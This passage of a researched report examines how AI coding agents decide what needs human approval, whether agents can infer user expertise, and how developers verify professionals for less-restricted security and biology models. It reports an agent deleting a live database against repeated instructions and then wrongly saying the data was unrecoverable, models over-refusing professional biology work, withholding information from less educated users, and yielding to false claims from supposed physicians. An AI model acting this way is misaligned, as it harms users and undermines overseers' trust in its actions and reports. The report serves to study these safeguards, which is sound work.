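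If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to ordinary prompts. The rules are the same for beginners and veterans, although users can add exceptions.

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%).

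The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only six that the check allowed, so adding these testers to the check would have achieved almost nothing. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, but the difference is consistent with research on drug alerts and other frequent warnings.

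Anthropic sells the product and ran the study, though an outside company recruited the testers and recorded their choices. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone whose database was at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The published results don't separate beginners from experts. Experts might do much better, but they would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the average tester to match the check.

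Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are safe. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

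The check also makes mistakes. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly permit an agent to overwrite the project's history. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

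Experts may get more freedom under this system without any special setting, because they are more likely to state exactly what the agent should delete or replace. The permission then comes from a clear instruction instead of an estimate of the person's skill.

Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems customers rely on. This advice assumes that users can tell which changes are high-stakes and whether they are safe, but a beginner may not be able to.

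### Can an agent recognise an expert?

AI models can already estimate a user's expertise from a conversation, at least for research. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model rated each user from novice to expert by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them.

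The rating reflected a person's expertise in the task at hand. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner, while an accountant who had never used the language but knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce counted as an expert.

Experts already got more work out of each instruction, with a typical prompt leading to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Because most of the difference in success was between novices and everyone else, an agent might only need to recognise novices, which is easier than ranking all its users.

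A person's job was a weaker predictor of success. People in software occupations had verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. An employer that gave agents more freedom whenever the user's job title was "software engineer" would be relying on this small average difference.

Models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user may look less expert because the session went badly and the agent had to keep correcting them. Success is also different from safety. A novice can give up without doing any damage, and an expert can delete something important while finishing the job.

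In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at one large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to do a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on how participants rated their own data-science experience and skills.

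The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to invent a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to define likely leavers by the same measurements it then used to predict them. For instance, it might count people who work late as leavers and then use late working to predict who leaves. Such a model can be over 90% accurate without helping to predict who will actually leave.

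Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of the models contained this error, and none of the participants who produced them noticed it. Those 11 participants included seven of the nine novices (78%) and four of the six experts (67%). If one more expert had missed the error, the experts' rate would have been higher than the novices'. Still, the only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the error were expert data scientists.

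Expertise made more difference to how well people understood their own work. Experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, and novices averaged 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. Ma and colleagues report that the experts with low scores had left nearly everything to the agent. One handed the work to three more agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

People who stayed involved got less done. Those with high understanding completed 30% of the work on average, compared with 76% for the others. The time limit probably made this trade-off harsher than it would be in most jobs, since the original hiring test gave applicants several days.

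Ma and colleagues propose that agents infer expertise from behaviour, such as whether users break up the problem, question assumptions and steer the method. The agent could then show novices the decisions they are skipping, suggest questions an expert would ask, and work in smaller steps with compulsory pauses. This would mainly add support for novices rather than remove safeguards for experts. Ma and colleagues did not test the proposal in their study, and they present their findings as ideas for larger experiments.

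An agent would also have to judge whether the user is paying attention now, because an expert who isn't looking may understand no more than a beginner. Cars, by contrast, monitor attention but not ability. Asking users wouldn't be enough. Seven of the 12 novices had said they would be more involved than they turned out to be, and none had said they would be less, though they were describing their usual work.

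Judging users' expertise from their prompts can also be misleading. Nine participants, six of them novices, began by pasting in the task description, so a program that treated precise wording as a sign of expertise could end up rating the person who wrote the description instead of the user.

### Seniority and damage at work

The best-known case of an agent causing damage for an inexperienced user involved Jason Lemkin, a software investor who is not an engineer. *Your AI Is Learning From Someone. Make Sure It's Your Best Engineer* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an app Lemkin was building. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin said he had told the agent 11 times, in capital letters, not to change anything without permission. The agent reported that the data was unrecoverable, but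 restoring an earlier version recovered it.

An engineer would probably have kept the live data separate from the version under development, so that the agent could not reach it. Lemkin's instructions were clear enough, but he did not know how to set up a safeguard that would work even if the agent disobeyed them.

Professionals have had trouble with AI agents too. After a December 2025 disruption at Amazon's cloud business, The Stack repeated a senior employee's account that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon blamed badly configured access controls and introduced compulsory peer review for access to production systems, but did not specify who counted as a peer. At Anthropic, the automated check stopped a command that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. These are single cases, and nobody seems to have published damage rates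 for novices and experts.

According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that senior engineers in Amazon's retail business would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The report followed a series of website failures. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

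Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of its retail site, according to internal documents obtained by CNBC. Extra scrutiny would then depend on what a change affects, regardless of who makes it.

The *AI Policy* of Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, sets strict conditions on AI-assisted work by outside contributors but exempts the project's maintainers, who have "proven themselves trustworthy". A record of good work on the same project is a better measure of skill than a job title, but talented newcomers don't have one yet.

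Most employers seem to have no settled approach. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. In the same survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the survey's sponsor sells AI code review and had an interest in that answer. If the bottleneck is real, sending every junior engineer's changes to a few seniors would make it worse, and the seniors might start approving changes without reading them.

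### Permissions by skill, by action or by both

An agent could ask for approval based on the user's skill, the action's reversibility, or both. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through other companies' software were irreversible. The testers had largely stopped catching anything by their 50th prompt. If agents asked only about irreversible actions, a user would reach 50 prompts after about 6,250 actions.

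Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, half for novices and half for experts. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, 800 of these are irreversible. Suppose also that 40 of the irreversible actions would do serious harm, 20 in each group. Novices who are asked to approve every action catch 5% of the harmful ones, as the testers did late in their sessions. Novices who see few prompts catch 17%, as the testers did early in their sessions. Experts who see few prompts catch half, though this figure is a guess.

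| Rule | Prompts | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| By skill: novices approve every action, experts approve none | 50,000 | 39 |
| By action: every user approves their own irreversible actions | 800 | 27 |
| By both: an expert approves every irreversible action | 800 | 20 |

Permissions based only on skill do worst here because they exhaust novices and leave experts' irreversible actions unchecked. Combining skill with reversibility does best, but only if experts catch more harmful actions than novices, which the tester experiment did not show. An automated check that caught 89% of the harmful actions would miss about four, fewer than any of these rules would.

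Skill would still matter when the check blocks an action. If the agent then asked a novice for confirmation and the novice approved as readily as the testers did, most of the check's benefit would be lost. An employer could let only certain people override a block on an irreversible action, much as a warehouse supervisor sets the top speed for each forklift driver. The decision threshold for trusting an operator supports this, because it is low for an edit that takes seconds to undo but so high for deleting a live database that few skill estimates would reach it.

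Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how people set up their systems. Lemkin's deleted database turned out to be recoverable because an earlier version existed. Regular backups and a separate copy for testing would give beginners more freedom without anyone having to measure their skill. But a backup can't retrieve confidential data that an agent has sent to a stranger, so sending it should count as irreversible. Whether users with a verified profession should get more freedom is a separate question, because it also involves people who intend harm.

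No permission setting would have caught the error in the hiring test. Creating a flawed model is completely reversible, and the damage comes later, when a manager believes it. To prevent such mistakes from causing harm, someone who understands the subject needs to review the result before anyone relies on it. Anthropic includes this kind of review in its own work. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude accounts for about 80% of the company's merged code and that human engineers are responsible for final approval.

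People may also review plans more critically than single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of the rejected plans will be matters of taste, but a plan at least gives specialists a chance to use their knowledge.

Seniority alone is a doubtful way to choose reviewers. In a separate exercise, Ma and colleagues gave participants a flawed analysis to check without AI. About 70% caught a mistake visible in the text, but nobody noticed that a written conclusion did not match the numbers beside it. An employer could plant similar errors in practice reviews and give the final say to the people who find them, whatever their job title.

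## Should proof of a profession unlock more from an AI system?

Besides deciding what an agent may do without asking, developers have to decide what an AI system will help with at all, and there the user's intent matters as much as their skill. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". An engineer might send it to fix the code, an intruder to break in, and a student as an exercise. The words are the same, so refusing everyone obstructs the engineer, while helping everyone also helps the intruder. Some developers now offer more help to people who prove who they are.

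### OpenAI's checks for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with what was then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Automated monitoring for suspicious security work sometimes hindered honest users, but less often if they had verified their identity.

In April OpenAI added more tiers, the highest of which gave members access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. It can, for example, look for malware in a program without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them.

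The programme now belongs to a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Red is for organisations that look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95.0%.

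Blue probably helps more than these figures suggest, because the test left out the everyday defensive work the tier is meant for. Advanced work, though, depends almost entirely on access to Red, and OpenAI accepts Red applications only from organisations. A few individuals have Red access as exceptions, but independent experts can apply only for Blue, however skilled they are.

Individual applicants show a government ID and go through further identity checks, and OpenAI considers signs such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a hardware passkey, a login secret that cannot be copied off its physical key. OpenAI announced that all individual members would need one from 1 September 2026, but its help page gives existing members until 1 October.

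### Anthropic's checks, and biology

Anthropic's equivalent has had three tiers since October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access, using a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Red Team Access is for organisations that do authorised attacks and covers up to 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access covers up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

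Red Team Access comes closest to checking competence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, such as the OSCP, which people earn by breaking into practice machines in a timed exam. But the certificates qualify the firm, so a colleague on the same team can have the same access without one. Defense Access is looser still, because if a company has Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user on it, whatever their job.

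In biology, the companies mostly verify institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from "vetted organizations". Its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, is open to approved businesses and to laboratories at American universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. In August 2026, Anthropic was still passing requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design from its Fable 5 model to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research, and promises trusted access later. Approval for security work doesn't lift these restrictions, because it changes only the security safeguards.

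Companies set these policies themselves and can change them when they like. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding rules on verifying who may use such models.

### What the checks establish

An identity check links an account to a named person, and a company registration or work email links that person to an organization, but neither shows the person's skill or intent. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of when models refuse dangerous biology questions, supports access for verified scientists but lists the difficulty of verifying intent as one of the main obstacles. Confirming that someone is a scientist also does not rule out risk. Anthropic has blocked life-science researchers because it suspected their work could contribute to weapons, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

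A check can still be useful if it changes the mix of people who get through. The rule for deciding whether to trust an operator's skill also applies to intent, where H is the harm from helping a malicious user and B is the benefit of helping a genuine one.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same risky technique and ten of them intend harm. If the harm from helping one malicious user is 500 times the benefit of helping one genuine user, helping the whole group is worthwhile only if fewer than about 0.2% of them are malicious. Here the share is 1%, so the system should refuse them all. Now suppose a check admits 90% of the genuine users and 10% of the malicious ones. That leaves 891 genuine users and one malicious one. The malicious share falls to 0.11%, so helping this group is worthwhile, but the check also excludes 99 genuine users.

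If H were 1,000 times B, the system should refuse even the verified group. This is a reason to keep some limits for everyone, as Anthropic does. *BioTIER* likewise recommends that models refuse one category of biological content to everyone except researchers who test the filters. It recommends making another category available to verified scientists under institutional oversight.

The calculation leaves out honest people who cause damage by accident. A verified beginner could take down a hospital's network during an authorised test. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to let an automated reviewer examine an agent's riskier actions before they run, which would protect against clumsy users as well as faulty agents. Developers could also check competence directly. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better AI than attackers, suggests that an independent body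 could accredit qualified security experts and that developers could require them to revalidate their access regularly. An accreditation with an up-to-date practical test would resemble the recurring tests that reactor operators take.

Neither company seems to have published figures on how often its current checks turn away genuine specialists. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates, but this refers to refused requests, not rejected applications. In the clearest case, OpenAI admitted a fault in its verification process and, after correcting it, removed some individuals' Blue access and told them to apply again. OpenAI does not say how many people were affected or how many were genuine defenders. Its support staff cannot overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected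 applicants try again after seven days.

### When the user only claims to be a doctor

Most people who mention their profession to a chatbot offer no proof. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude might give more latitude to someone asking about maximum medication doses if there is good evidence that they are a doctor, while remembering that people can pose as one. A company that builds a product on Claude can also tell it to trust what users say about their occupation. That seems reasonable for a hospital's internal system, where users have already verified their identity through a staff login.

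When the user's identity is uncertain, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for the whole group. By that standard, a claim to be a nurse should make little difference when the answer is printed on the medicine's packet, or when the request is so dangerous that the AI should refuse even if only one in a million people making the claim were lying. The claim matters most for requests between these extremes.

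A claimed title can also make a model less accurate. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly downloadable models on medical questions, challenging their correct answers with a false claim. The models gave way to 5.1% of challenges from supposed laypeople and 9.0% of those from supposed physicians. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving way were 2.62 times as high for supposed physicians as for supposed laypeople. The models also gave way more often to supposed medical students (8.2%) than to supposed nurses (5.8%), which is hard to justify by what each group is likely to know.

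The effect varied widely between models, with one giving way to physicians 20.8% of the time and another only 0.5%. All the false claims were planted, so the experiment does not show how often real doctors mislead a chatbot. But a doctor who is wrong needs the correction as much as a patient does, and a model that gives way to the title withdraws that correction.

### Answers that vary with the user's background

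The way users write can change the answers they receive, even if they don't claim a profession. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described the same psychiatric cases to 41 models in three styles: a clinician's shorthand, a relative's plain prose and a patient's hasty typing. The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of answers to the clinician's version and 95% of answers to the other two. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 18% and 86%, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro they barely differed. These percentages may be too high, because the program that counted the recommendations found more of them than human checkers did in a sample.

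The models also suggested different treatments depending on who was asking. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, they suggested two antipsychotic drugs in about 84% of answers to clinicians and 13% to 19% of answers to patients and relatives. Doctors sometimes add these drugs when the first treatment works only partly. Answers to clinicians were also far more likely to give a dose.

Some of this gap is sensible, since patients cannot prescribe for themselves. Flathers and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers, so they did not measure whether anyone received worse advice. The clinician's version also named the diagnosis, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a nurse typing quickly on a phone might get the patient's answer, and a patient who never hears of a second option cannot ask a doctor about it.

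Models may also respond to details that are not evidence of competence. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked inside three small, older models for a signal that rises when users describe themselves as experts. Naming a relevant profession raised this signal for nearly every occupation they tried, as it should. But whether users called themselves "high income" or "low income" also affected how difficult the answers were to read. Stating an occupation generally reduced such differences.

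An AI system may help beginners by simplifying its wording, but not by giving less accurate answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models answered less accurately for users with less education or weaker English, and least accurately for users with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. The models in that study are long out of date, so someone should repeat it on current ones. If the problem persists, a system that adjusts to apparent expertise will give the worst answers to the people least able to notice.

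### Exclusion, privacy and stolen accounts

Critics of verification can point to skilled people it excludes. Individual members of OpenAI's programme need a paid plan and a hardware key, and the programme is not available in every region. A discounted pair of keys costs $68, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026), although most other certified keys also work. OpenAI replies that clear, objective criteria are better than arbitrary decisions about who deserves access. It has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. That could help a water company with a small budget, though not a freelance tester who can afford the fee but has no organisation to apply through.

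The privacy objection is that honest specialists have to hand over identity documents and let the developer keep records of sensitive work. Anthropic requires data retention in its programme, with exemptions for some organisations, and says it needs the data to detect misuse. This is a fair reply, because monitoring can reveal something about intent at the moment of use, which an ID check cannot. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. But stored data can leak, as it did in 2025 when a breach at one of OpenAI's suppliers exposed customers' names and email addresses, according to Axios.

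Verified accounts are also attractive to thieves. Researchers have found what appear to be stolen login details for 20 million ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's hardware keys are meant to prevent such theft. According to Biometric Update, the ID check connects a person to the account once, while the key protects each later login. A hardware key cannot stop members from willingly sharing their access, and people who lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. Organisations are also vulnerable through API keys, the passwords their software uses to reach a model. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen one soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer accept API keys for that tier.
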